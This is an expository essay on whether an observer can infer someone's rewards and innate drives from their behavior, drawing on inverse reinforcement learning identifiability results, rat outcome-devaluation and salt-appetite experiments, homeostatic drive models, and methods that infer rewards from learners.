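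In the circuit, any second discount factor satisfies the condition, but a second environment may not. Suppose a new bus takes the person from home straight to the café. Once they have adjusted, the indifferent person leaves home with probability 0.80, the gym lover with probability 0.67 and the gym hater with probability 0.88. These probabilities distinguish the three people but don't determine the value of home, because the same actions lead there as before, so a change in v(home) alters the rewards in the same way in both environments. If the circuit instead ran in reverse, from home to the café to the gym, the policies from the original and reversed circuits would together determine everything except the constant.

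A known deadline can also help. The last choice before it affects only the immediate reward and how things end, so if we know what each ending is worth to the person, that choice shows how the immediate rewards compare. Cao and colleagues show that the choices leading up to the deadline can then reveal the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward stays the same over time and the available actions lead to a sufficiently varied mix of states. But this requires watching many runs up to the same deadline, which a person rarely provides.

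These results are encouraging, but they depend on three demanding conditions. The two situations must differ substantially, since discount factors of 0.50 and 0.49 would produce such similar policies that small errors in the measured probabilities would become large errors in the reward. The researcher must also know both discount factors, which can't be inferred from a settled policy because the formula for R gives a reward that fits the policy for any γ. Finally, the person's reward must stay the same while their circumstances change.

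Cao and colleagues also assume that the reward depends on the state and the action but not on where the action leads. In the bus example, leaving home must be equally rewarding whether the person is going to the gym or the café. If the reward can differ, the bus adds a new unknown as well as new data. Observing the person on different routes then can't rule out potential shaping, but this is harmless if the discount factor stays the same, because shaping doesn't change the best policy on any route.

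### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

So far, we have assumed that the researcher knows exactly how the person chooses. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied how wrong a model of choice can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They compared three standard models. The first assumes that the person always takes an optimal action. The second, Boltzmann rationality, applies a softmax to the long-run value of each action, calculated as if all later choices will be optimal. The third is the entropy-regularized model from the gym example.

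The model of perfect choice tolerates no error. With the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward still has the right best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But it ranks all policies correctly only if the researcher is wrong about nothing except β. Likewise, the entropy-regularized model gives the right ranking only if the researcher is wrong about nothing except the size of the bonus for variety. Boltzmann and entropy-regularized choosers look much alike, but an entropy-regularized chooser may favor an action that isn't the best one, so a researcher who confuses the two can infer a reward with the wrong best policy.

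None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. They show that, however small the mistake, no model that shares the relevant ambiguities can guarantee an error below 0.5. With an error that large, the inferred reward may have almost nothing to do with the true one.

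A simple gamble shows how this can happen. If an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and the person's behavior depends only on the average reward, then rewards of 1 and 1 fit the behavior exactly as well as rewards of 1,001 and −999. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution. If the odds then shift from 50:50 to 51:49, the average stays at 1 in the first case but rises to 21 in the second. Potential shaping causes the same problem when the discount factor γ is wrong, because the amounts it adds and later subtracts no longer cancel. With a potential of 1,000, an error of 0.01 in γ leaves 10 units of reward uncancelled.

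Skalse and Abate also show that the ambiguity is harmless under the Boltzmann and entropy-regularized models if the model is correct and nothing changes, because every reward that fits the behavior then ranks all policies the same way. The gym lover and the gym hater would agree about which routines on the original circuit are better, so a helper could plan a day on that circuit equally well for either of them. The helper would go wrong only after a change like the new bus.

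These are worst-case results that involve strange rewards. Few people have drives in which two outcomes of one action are worth 1,001 and −999 and almost cancel. The 2023 paper acknowledges that its negative results may not hold if we can exclude some rewards in advance. For example, if only one step in the environment carries any reward, a mistake about γ no longer matters. The 2024 paper also proves that tiny errors in the observed policy can produce large errors in the reward, but the proof relies on people who care about almost nothing. It cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of choice led to large errors that shrank as the models improved. How much these results matter in practice therefore depends on which drives we consider implausible, and we can't judge that from the behavior itself.

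Ordinary errors can also badly mislead an observer about what a person wants. In an essay on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. They fitted two models to the person's daily choices. The first assumed a rational person who makes random errors. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally did the work, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now treated the whole sequence as random. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, under which an unpleasant job seems much worse today than the same job tomorrow. It never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

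Wrong assumptions about what a person knows can be just as misleading. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has closed. If we assumed the person knew it was closed, we would infer that they wanted a walk.

### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can't separate a person's rewards from the biases that make them procrastinate, forget and misjudge. They model a person as a reward R, which represents what the person wants, paired with a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. To keep the argument simple, they assume that the policy picks one action in each state and that the observer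 knows the policy perfectly.

Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Take the action with the highest reward | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lowest reward | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Take tea, whatever the rewards are | Tea |

The same recipes work for any policy π. The fully rational person has a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each state and 0 for everything else. The fully anti-rational person has the same rewards with their signs reversed, and a planner that seeks the lowest reward. The third person has a reward of zero for everything, and a planner that ignores rewards and produces π directly. Because this last planner ignores rewards, it is compatible with every other reward function too, so behavior cannot rule out any reward function.

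A change in the planner can make up for a change in the reward, much as in Anderson's argument about mental images. Observing the person in more environments helped with the gym, but it doesn't help here, because π can already include what the person does in every situation.

Because a person's behavior doesn't rule out any reward, someone who wants to help them can't be sure of avoiding a bad result. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards. It shows that whatever the helper does, there is some reward for which the result falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

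When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but that preference does not rule out the silly pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the silly pairs are no more complicated than the sensible one, measuring a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy. That instruction is short, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Short instructions also turn the policy into each of the three silly pairs, as the recipes for tea and coffee show, so none of those pairs can be much more complex than the policy. The silly pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

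Simplicity also does little to distinguish a sensible reward from its opposite. We can start with the planner-reward pair that we would consider the true description of a person, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it again before using it. The policy is the same and the program is only slightly longer. Under a simplicity rule, it would be almost as plausible that the person wants everything they appear to avoid.

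Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible pair is probably much more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify the form and size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about between and within cultures and sometimes change their own minds about. They offer this claim about greater complexity as a conjecture. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because simplicity couldn't pick out the sensible pair even if all the pairs were equally complex.

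Program lengths depend on the programming language, so someone could get around the problem by designing a language in which the sensible pair has a very short program. But they would need to know the sensible pair already. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count running time as well as length, and similar silly pairs still count as simple under those too.

### Assumptions that could settle it

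People infer each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. Their result shows that inferring rewards requires information beyond the behavior, not that it is hopeless.

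*Humans interpreting humans* proposes one such assumption, that people's models of each other's preferences and rationality are evidence about those preferences. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you, they are probably angry with you, and most people would agree, including the attacker. The essay attributes this agreement to evolution, which gave people similar machinery for judging themselves and others. That is a plausible reason to trust such judgments in everyday cases, but it also makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks, because people with the same machinery would make the same mistakes.

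Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, accept the impossibility result and recommend fixing some features of the person by assumption and inferring the rest. For instance, a researcher might fix a doctor's goals and infer how flexible the doctor's decisions are. Researchers already do this in studies with slot machines when they set a payout to 1 and infer α and β. The results can be useful, but they hold only if the assumptions are right, and researchers can't fully check those assumptions from the behavior.

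Rohin Shah and colleagues tried a more ambitious option in 2019, which was to learn people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call the attempt promising in a later version of their paper. In one version of the method, a flexible planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit a systematically irrational agent. This assumes that the agent is not too far from rational. Another version trains the planner on examples where the researcher already knows the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner and the reward in separate steps poses significant practical challenges.

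A laboratory game with payouts may be the closest a researcher can get to knowing a real person's reward. The researcher could measure someone's biases in such games and then use them to infer what the person wants elsewhere. This would work only if the player values the payouts as the researcher assumes and has the same biases outside the game. Both assumptions are reasonable to investigate, but the choices in the game don't establish either one.

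Examining a person's brain activity may also help identify their drives. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who matches an opponent's bet. Perhaps the player wants the money and has worked out from the cards that the opponent is unlikely to win. Or perhaps the player is in love with the opponent, wants to lose, and has concluded from the opponent's confidence that the opponent's hand is even better. The rewards in these two explanations are exact opposites. We would favor the first if we could see that the decision came from a calculation about cards, and the second if it came from a reading of the opponent's mood. But someone still has to establish which brain activity is the calculation about cards, and this requires its own assumptions.

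### Can prediction do without the split?

Every compatible pair produces the same policy and therefore makes the same predictions. Someone who always picks tea will pick it again whether they love tea or hate it and seek out what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the policy, so can already predict every action. The problem therefore seems irrelevant to anyone who only wants to predict or imitate a person.

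The reply doesn't cover people who want to help. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available, perhaps because he believes relapse is inevitable. A model in which he values smoking would predict his behavior well in many circumstances. But someone who relied on that model to help him would offer him cigarettes, which most of us would think a mistake.

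Even for prediction, the reply fails if the observer has only a snapshot of behavior and the person goes on learning. Suppose an observer knows only the settled policy of the gym lover and the gym hater, and the new bus then starts running. A copy of that policy would keep leaving home with probability 0.8, but the gym lover would eventually settle at 0.67 and the gym hater at 0.88. The observer needs to know the reward to predict where each of them will end up, and also the learning rule to predict how they will get there.

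The ambiguity between wants and reasoning remains if the observer knows how the person would act after any history, including how they would adjust to the bus. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers this case because a state can include everything that has happened so far. The observer could then predict the person's learning without separating their wants from their reasoning.

However, a real observer sees only one history and has to extrapolate from it. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a model that assumes the person enjoys boring work will be right 99 percent of the time. A model that includes the real goal but gets a few details wrong could easily be right less often. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the first model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work.

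Prediction still doesn't require resolving every ambiguity. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged on every history, including unobserved ones, so the predictions are the same either way. Prediction only requires resolving differences that would affect behavior after a change. In the gym example, it requires knowing how much of the appeal of leaving home comes from the gym. The settled routine doesn't show this, but the way the person adjusts to the bus might.

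## Can innate drives be told apart from acquired wants?

We can sometimes tell innate drives from acquired wants, but rarely by watching someone's ordinary life, because the two can produce the same choices for years. We can usually distinguish them only after something changes, such as what an action leads to or the state of the person's body.

The rewards in the previous section could be primary (innate) or secondary (learned). Some are easy to classify. For example, *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* lists sweet and salty tastes as primary.

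Many adult wants are harder to classify. Someone who enjoys praise may have an innate drive for approval, or may have learned as a child that praise tends to come with food and comfort. Some behavior is habitual and doesn't aim at a reward. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) distinguishes habits, which particular stimuli trigger because of past reinforcement, from goal-directed actions, which depend on what the action causes and how much the individual values that outcome.

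### Three reasons to play the piano

Suppose three people choose each evening between playing the piano and watching television. The music lover innately likes the sound, which makes an evening of playing worth 1. The praise seeker doesn't care about the sound but has learned to expect praise worth 1. The creature of habit has a habit of playing after dinner, and its strength, also 1, takes the place of an expected reward. Television is worth 0 to all three, and each has β = 2, so each plays with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88.

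As long as the family praises every performance, no record of these evenings can distinguish the three. The praise seeker's learned value leads to the same choices as the music lover's innate reward. Two changes would separate them. The family could stop giving praise. If the praise seeker has a learning rate of 0.5, two performances without praise would reduce the value of playing from 1 to 0.25. Or the piano could go badly out of tune while the family keeps praising the playing.

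| Chance of playing | Usual evening | After two performances without praise | After the piano goes out of tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music lover | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Praise seeker | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Creature of habit | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The habit survives both changes at first, though it would probably weaken in time. Even with all three columns, we wouldn't know whether the praise seeker's liking for praise is innate. To find out, we would have to break the link between praise and whatever it predicts, but a lifetime of experience has paired praise with many other good things.

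### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists have run rat experiments similar to the out-of-tune piano case since the early 1980s. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first, by Adams and Dickinson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let one group eat the pellets and injected those rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. A comparison group received the pellets and injections at separate times. When the experimenters returned the lever, the rats that had associated the pellets with illness pressed it less than the comparison group did.

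This procedure is called outcome devaluation. The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then what pressing led to. They must have combined two things they already knew, that the lever produced pellets and that the pellets were now unpleasant. If pressing had been purely a habit, they would have kept pressing as before. Later work found that rats with a lot of practice do keep pressing for a reward they no longer want.

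In one version for people, described in *Impaired belief updating and devaluation in adult women with bulimia nervosa*, participants learned which button opened each of several boxes to earn points and reveal a picture of an animal. The experimenters then crossed out some of the animals, and participants had to choose the button that led to an animal that still counted. This can show whether someone is pursuing a goal or following a habit, but not why they care about points.

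Inferring drives from devaluation is also complicated because a change in what the body needs doesn't always change what an animal works for. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, alternated 32 rats between thirst and free access to water for six days. Half tasted a flavored drink only when thirsty, and the other half only when they had plenty of water. All then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Finally, the experimenters gave half of each group unlimited water and tested every rat with a lever that no longer delivered anything.

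Rats that were no longer thirsty pressed 40 percent as often as in their last training session if they had tasted the drink in that state before, and 107 percent as often if they had only ever tasted it when thirsty. The two groups that were still thirsty pressed 66 and 53 percent as often. Each group had eight rats, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable, but only the first group differed reliably from the rest. In a second experiment with two actions and two drinks, the effect was specific to the action that had earned the drink in question.

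Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, because an animal has to learn from experience what a reward is worth in a given bodily state. It also applies when an animal goes from fed to hungry. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a novel food. Hunger didn't make them press more unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

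An observer who saw only lever presses could therefore easily conclude that thirst has no effect on how much a rat wants a drink, because the value that guides the rat's pressing has not yet adjusted to the change in its need.

The psychologist Robert Rescorla questioned whether rats need this experience, after finding that a single pairing with illness reduced their responses without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues think the effect depends on how close an action is to the reward. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose, then made half of them ill immediately and the other half six hours later. The next day, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action too. A researcher could therefore draw opposite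 conclusions about how much the same rat values sucrose, depending on which action they counted.

### A sudden taste for salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) found a case in which behavior changed at once. They placed tubes in the mouths of 12 rats to deliver liquids the rats wouldn't drink voluntarily. A metal lever appeared with a distinctive sound, followed by a squirt of water with 9 percent salt, about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever and sound came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats learned to retreat from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall, and to approach and nibble the sugar lever.

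After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever.

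None of the rats had yet tasted the salt water in the new state. When the experimenters delivered it, the rats licked as they would for a pleasant taste, 40 times as much as on any earlier day. Once their sodium levels returned to normal, the rats' attraction to the lever partly reversed, although they had not tasted the strong salt water again.

These results seem to conflict with the lever-pressing studies, where the rats didn't act as if they knew that a new bodily state had changed what a reward was worth. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes suggests that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to a prediction that salt is about to arrive, and treat it as good or bad depending on the body's sodium level. The salt squirt came as soon as its lever withdrew, so the prediction was immediate. A rat that presses a lever for a drink still has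 to walk over and get it. Byrnes proposes that these immediate bodily predictions fade over even a few seconds and steps, so the rat relies on a value it learned earlier.

This fits the finding about the two actions in sequence, but it isn't the only possible explanation of the salt result. Byrnes points out that the rats may have been slightly short of salt at times and eaten slightly salty food, and then generalized from those experiences.​

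This alternative seems less likely, because the rats would have had to apply what they had learned about mild saltiness to a taste that had disgusted them at least 50 times. Byrnes doesn't favor it either, but thinks it is worth checking.

Before the injection, even a complete record of these rats' lives would have shown only that they avoided strong salt. A rat with no salt drive could have produced the same record, because the two would behave identically as long as their bodies had enough sodium. The same problem applies to people, since *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes that modern humans almost never experience sodium deficiency. A drive can fail to show in a person's behavior for a lifetime if the body never enters the state that activates it.

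### Drives as distances from a set point

One way to represent such drives is to make reward depend on the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, such as temperature and glucose. Each level has an ideal value, or set point, written h*. The drive D is a measure of how far the body is from all its set points:

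D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how quickly the drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For example, let n = 4 and m = 2. If water is the only need, the drive is the square of the shortfall. A drink that restores one unit is worth 16 − 9 = 7 to an animal that is four units short, but only 1 to an animal that is one unit short. At the set point, the same drink is worth −1 because it overshoots. If the animal is four units short of both water and food, the drink is worth about 4.3 instead of 7. This reflects how one strong need can suppress interest in satisfying another.

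The model explains why the value of salt could reverse without new learning. The value of one unit goes from −1 to 7 as soon as the animal is four units short, if it can sense its own state and recognize salt. To explain the lever-pressing results, the model needs a further rule for when a change in reward affects the value that guides an action.

To find a set point, a researcher could start by observing when an animal stops consuming something. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals received water either entirely by mouth or partly through a tube into the stomach. They stopped after the same total amount either way, as the model predicts if they were returning to a set point. But the researcher can infer only the size of the shortfall from this amount. An animal that drinks four units might have gone from 6 to 10 or from 16 to 20, so the researcher also has to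 measure the level in the body.

Finding n and m requires varying the needs. With a single need, D depends only on the ratio n/m, so n = 4 and m = 2 give the same rewards as n = 6 and m = 3. With two needs at once, the rewards differ. For the animal that is four units short of both food and water, the drink gives a reward of about 4.3 with the first pair and 3.3 with the second. A person who always eats and drinks on time provides little evidence about n or m.

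Learning can also make a set point look different from what it is. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, experimenters gave animals a cue each day before injecting them with alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared because the animals learned to warm up in advance. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Someone who saw only that day might have concluded that the animals had a higher set point.

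Even perfect measurements of someone's settled choices can't show whether they enjoy relief from thirst or simply dislike being thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for an animal that discounts the future, maximizing the reward from reducing a drive leads to the same behavior as minimizing the discounted total of the drive. The two descriptions differ only by potential shaping and a change of scale.

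### Where do social drives come from?

Hunger and thirst correspond to levels in the body that researchers can measure. It is much less clear what they should measure for a social drive, such as the drive to be liked or admired, and people disagree about how much of such a drive is innate.

Byrnes thinks human social behavior rests on a small set of innate drives that all people share. Learning then attaches these drives to particular people and activities. If the most admired pupils at a school take up skateboarding, others may start wanting to skateboard too. Nobody is born with a drive to skateboard, but Byrnes argues that social instincts can create new desires just as hunger can. On this view, people imitate others because they want to, even if they aren't aware of it.

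Others give culture and early experience a larger role. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children acquire many ways of thinking from the culture around them. One critic of Byrnes has extended this idea to kindness, suggesting that children may absorb it without any reward when the people around them treat it as normal. Culture might also shape the conditions in which social drives develop, which would make some of those drives partly learned.

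Byrnes replies that in every culture people know they could be cruel or dishonest. Kindness therefore can't just be an unquestioned assumption, and people who choose it must be acting on their desires. This is a good argument that a desire is involved, but it doesn't show that the desire is innate. The praise seeker also acts on a desire, and we couldn't tell from the piano playing where that desire came from.

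Animal studies suggest that even basic drives depend partly on experience. Burton and Balleine cite studies in which rat pups deprived of food did not seek it unless they had previously eaten while hungry, and the same was true of water and thirst. In an earlier study, young rats ate too little the first time they went hungry and learned to eat more. If experience shapes hunger this much, it probably has some effect on the desire for approval too. But the pups presumably learned from eating because they had some innate response to food, so these studies don't count against an innate core.

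People probably share some innate responses to social events, and culture probably has a strong effect on which events produce them. A move to a new culture could provide some evidence about a particular person's wants. Someone with a strong drive for approval should gradually adopt whatever earns approval there. Someone who has come to value particular conduct for its own sake may keep to it even when others disapprove, although a habit could look the same for a while. Raising children without the relevant experience would be the cleanest experiment, but it would be unethical.

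### Using the species to learn about one person

Knowledge of the species can fill some of the gaps in one person's record. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the taste of seawater becomes rewarding when people are short of sodium. Someone who knows this can predict how a person would respond to salt when short of sodium, even if that has never happened to them. Knowledge of the species also makes some strange explanations of ordinary behavior less plausible, such as that a tea drinker hates tea and seeks out what they hate. This knowledge comes from other people and animals, so recording more of the person's own choices can't replace it.

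The formula for drives offers a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution may have tuned the set points and the parameters n and m. If so, researchers could use studies of many people to establish the form of the equation and typical values, then adjust those values using measurements of one person. This would take far less data than estimating everything from that person alone, but the estimates could be wrong for an unusual person whose record contains little evidence to correct the typical values.

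Some drives may vary less between individuals than the behavior they produce. Before the salt experiment, Robinson and Berridge sorted most of their rats by whether they approached a lever that signaled food or the dish where the food arrived. Both kinds of rat were equally attracted to the salt lever when they needed salt. But with only 12 rats, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

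Knowledge about the whole species is less useful for identifying acquired wants, because those depend on the individual's experiences. If we knew that everyone has an innate drive for approval, we would have a good explanation of why someone might play the piano for praise. We would still have to find out whether a particular pianist does, since one who plays for love of music would have the same innate drive.

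## Does watching someone learn reveal more than watching settled habits?

Watching someone learn reveals more than watching their settled habits, provided we know how they learn. Settled choices depend on how the options compare with each other, but a learner's early choices also depend on how each option compares with what the learner expected. Early choices can therefore show whether an option pleased or disappointed the learner. To work out what the option is worth to them, we also need to know what they expected.

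### The keen player and the reluctant player

Suppose each of the two slot machines now pays a fixed amount on every play. To a keen player, a play is worth 1 on the left machine and 2 on the right. A reluctant player values the money just as much but finds each play tedious, which lowers its worth by 2, so a play is worth −1 on the left and 0 on the right. Both players follow the delta rule with α = 0.5 and β = 2, starting with value estimates of 0 for both machines.

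After many plays on each machine, the players' learned values match these payoffs. Both players value the right machine 1 more than the left, so each chooses left with probability 1/(1 + exp(2)), or about 0.12. As long as they must pick one of the machines, no record of these settled choices can show which player enjoys the game. If they could walk away, and walking away were worth 0 to both, the one who enjoys the game would be more likely to stay.

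Their early choices differ. Suppose each player tries the left machine first. The keen player's value for it rises to 0.5 while the right machine's stays at 0, so the keen player chooses left again with probability 0.73. The reluctant player's value for the left machine falls to −0.5, which lowers that probability to 0.27. Seeing a player return to the left machine would therefore favor that player being the keen one by odds of about 2.7 to 1.

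This works only if we know that both players started at 0. The last column of the table shows a reluctant player who expected the worst and started with values of −2.

| | Keen player, starts at 0 | Reluctant player, starts at 0 | Reluctant player, starts at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (left, right) | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Values after one try of left | 0.5, 0 | −0.5, 0 | −1.5, −2 |
| Chance of repeating left | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
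| Settled chance of left | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The match in the first and last columns continues after every possible history. If we add any constant c to both the payoffs and the starting values, the delta rule gives

(Q + c) + α[(r + c) − (Q + c)] = [Q + α(r − Q)] + c

Every value stays exactly c higher, and softmax depends only on the differences between values. A change in a player's initial expectations can therefore offset a change in their drives. Someone who likes the game less, but also expected less by the same amount, will learn in exactly the same way.

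We can count how much learning reveals here. The game has six unknowns: two payoffs, two starting values, α and β. Settled choices reveal only one number, which is β times the difference between the payoffs. If we could observe the player's choice probabilities after every history, we would get four. The log-odds before the first play give β times the difference between the starting values. One play on the left changes the log-odds by αβ times the gap between the left payoff and its starting value. A second play changes them by 1 − α times as much, which gives α and then β times the gap. Plays on the right give the corresponding gap for that machine. The two things we can't learn are the overall scale and the location of zero. (If a payoff equals its starting value, playing that machine changes nothing.)

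*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proved a more general version for Q-learning, which extends the delta rule by adding to each reward the discounted value of the best action available next. Potential shaping can change how such a learner reaches a settled policy. But a learner with shaped rewards makes the same choices as one with unshaped rewards whose starting values for all actions in each state s are higher by Φ(s), if both have the same experiences. For example, the gym lover and the gym hater would normally learn their shared routine in different ways. If the gym lover started out expecting 2 more from the gym than the indifferent person, and the gym hater 2 less, all three would make the same choices from the first day.

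### Working backward from each improvement

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person has finished learning. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, instead tried to infer a reward from two consecutive policies of someone who is still improving. Their learner works out the long-run value Q₁ of each action under the current policy π₁, including a bonus for variety, and then switches to the policy

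π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ₁(s, a))

They inverted this update to get a reward that explains the change:

R(s, a) = (1/β)[log π₂(a|s) + γE D(s′)]

Here D(s′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π₂ from π₁ in the next state, which measures how much the two policies differ there. Jacq and colleagues proved that this reward differs from the learner's own only by potential shaping.

Cao and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a settled policy. Two snapshots of this learner therefore reveal no more about the reward than its final policy would, though the observer doesn't have to wait for the learner to finish learning. The keen and reluctant players revealed more because they adjusted gradually from a starting expectation. This learner evaluates its current policy completely before each update, so its starting expectations have no effect.

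Jacq and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world. From two exact policies, they recovered a reward that let a new agent achieve the best possible score of 5.68, although the learner's improved policy had scored only 0.72. They then gave the observer 1,000 state-action pairs after each update instead of the exact policies, and had it assume the wrong value for the variety bonus. The observer still outscored three of the four types of learner, all but a Q-learner, which averaged 3.99 against the observer's 3.65. The inferred rewards were therefore useful in that grid, but these scores don't establish that they matched the learners' own rewards.

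Real learners also get worse at times. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore assumed only that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that most increases expected reward. The policy depends on a list of numbers θ, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from a wall. The update is

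θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(t) ∇ψ(t) ω

where η is the step size, ω holds the unknown weights, and ∇ψ describes how a small change in θ would change the amount of each feature the learner collects. If the observer knows everything except ω, finding it is an ordinary least-squares problem, as long as the features affect the updates in sufficiently different ways.

With two slot machines, θ can be the log-odds of choosing left. If P is the chance of choosing left and η is the step size, each update adds η × P(1 − P) × (left payoff − right payoff). Suppose the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.1. The left machine is worth 1 more than the right if η is 0.4, but 2 more if η is 0.2, so an observer who doesn't know the step size can't determine the scale of the rewards. The formula also contains only the difference between the payoffs, so a player who likes playing and one who dislikes it would behave identically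 if they learned this way and that difference were the same for both. At P = 0.99 the update would be about 25 times smaller than at P = 0.5, so a nearly settled learner reveals very little.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, allowed the reward to be any function that a neural network can represent. Their learner updates after each action:

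θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η γᵗ R ∇log π(a|s)

A positive reward R makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so watching this learner would show whether it was keen or reluctant. But many versions of the rule first subtract a baseline from R. If the baseline is unknown, the ambiguity returns, because adding the same constant to the baseline and to every reward leaves the learner's behavior unchanged. This is a realistic concern, since Ashwood and colleagues needed an adjustable baseline to account for most of the learning in their mice.

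The table shows what each method takes as given.

| Method | What the observer must know | What the method estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Jacq and colleagues | Update rule, β and discount factor. The exact version also needs both policies and where actions lead. | Reward up to shaping. The version for observed behavior also estimates the policies. |
| Ramponi and colleagues | Update rule and reward features. The exact version also needs the policy parameters and step sizes. | Reward weights. The version for observed behavior also estimates the policy parameters and step sizes. |
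| Sivakumar and colleagues | Update rule and a small, known step size. | Policy parameters and reward. |

Estimating a changing policy is difficult because each version produces only a little behavior. Sivakumar and colleagues pool consecutive runs and treat them as if one policy had produced them all. Larger pools reduce the noise but mix more stages of learning. If a person made only one choice between updates, a researcher would have to rely heavily on pooling.

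### Why exploration is informative

If an observer knows only that a learner eventually chooses well, meaning that their average reward approaches that of the best option, the observer can learn which option is best but can't reliably learn anything more about the rewards. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. For example, a player who always picks the left of two machines fits this description whether left is the only machine worth playing or both are equally good.

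They got a stronger result for a learner who keeps choosing by softmax with a known β, and whose estimates approach the true rewards. The observer can count how often the learner takes each action and use the logarithms of those frequencies to recover the rewards up to a constant. But this method relies on the choices the learner makes after its estimates have settled. The early choices add error, which fades as the record gets longer.

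Early choices are more useful if the observer knows how the learner explores. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied learners that give each machine a bonus based on how uncertain they are about it, and so keep returning to machines they haven't tried much. How often such a learner goes back to the worse machine is evidence of how much worse it seems to the learner. Guo and colleagues showed that an observer can estimate the average payouts from the choices alone, but that the accuracy depends on how much the learner explores.

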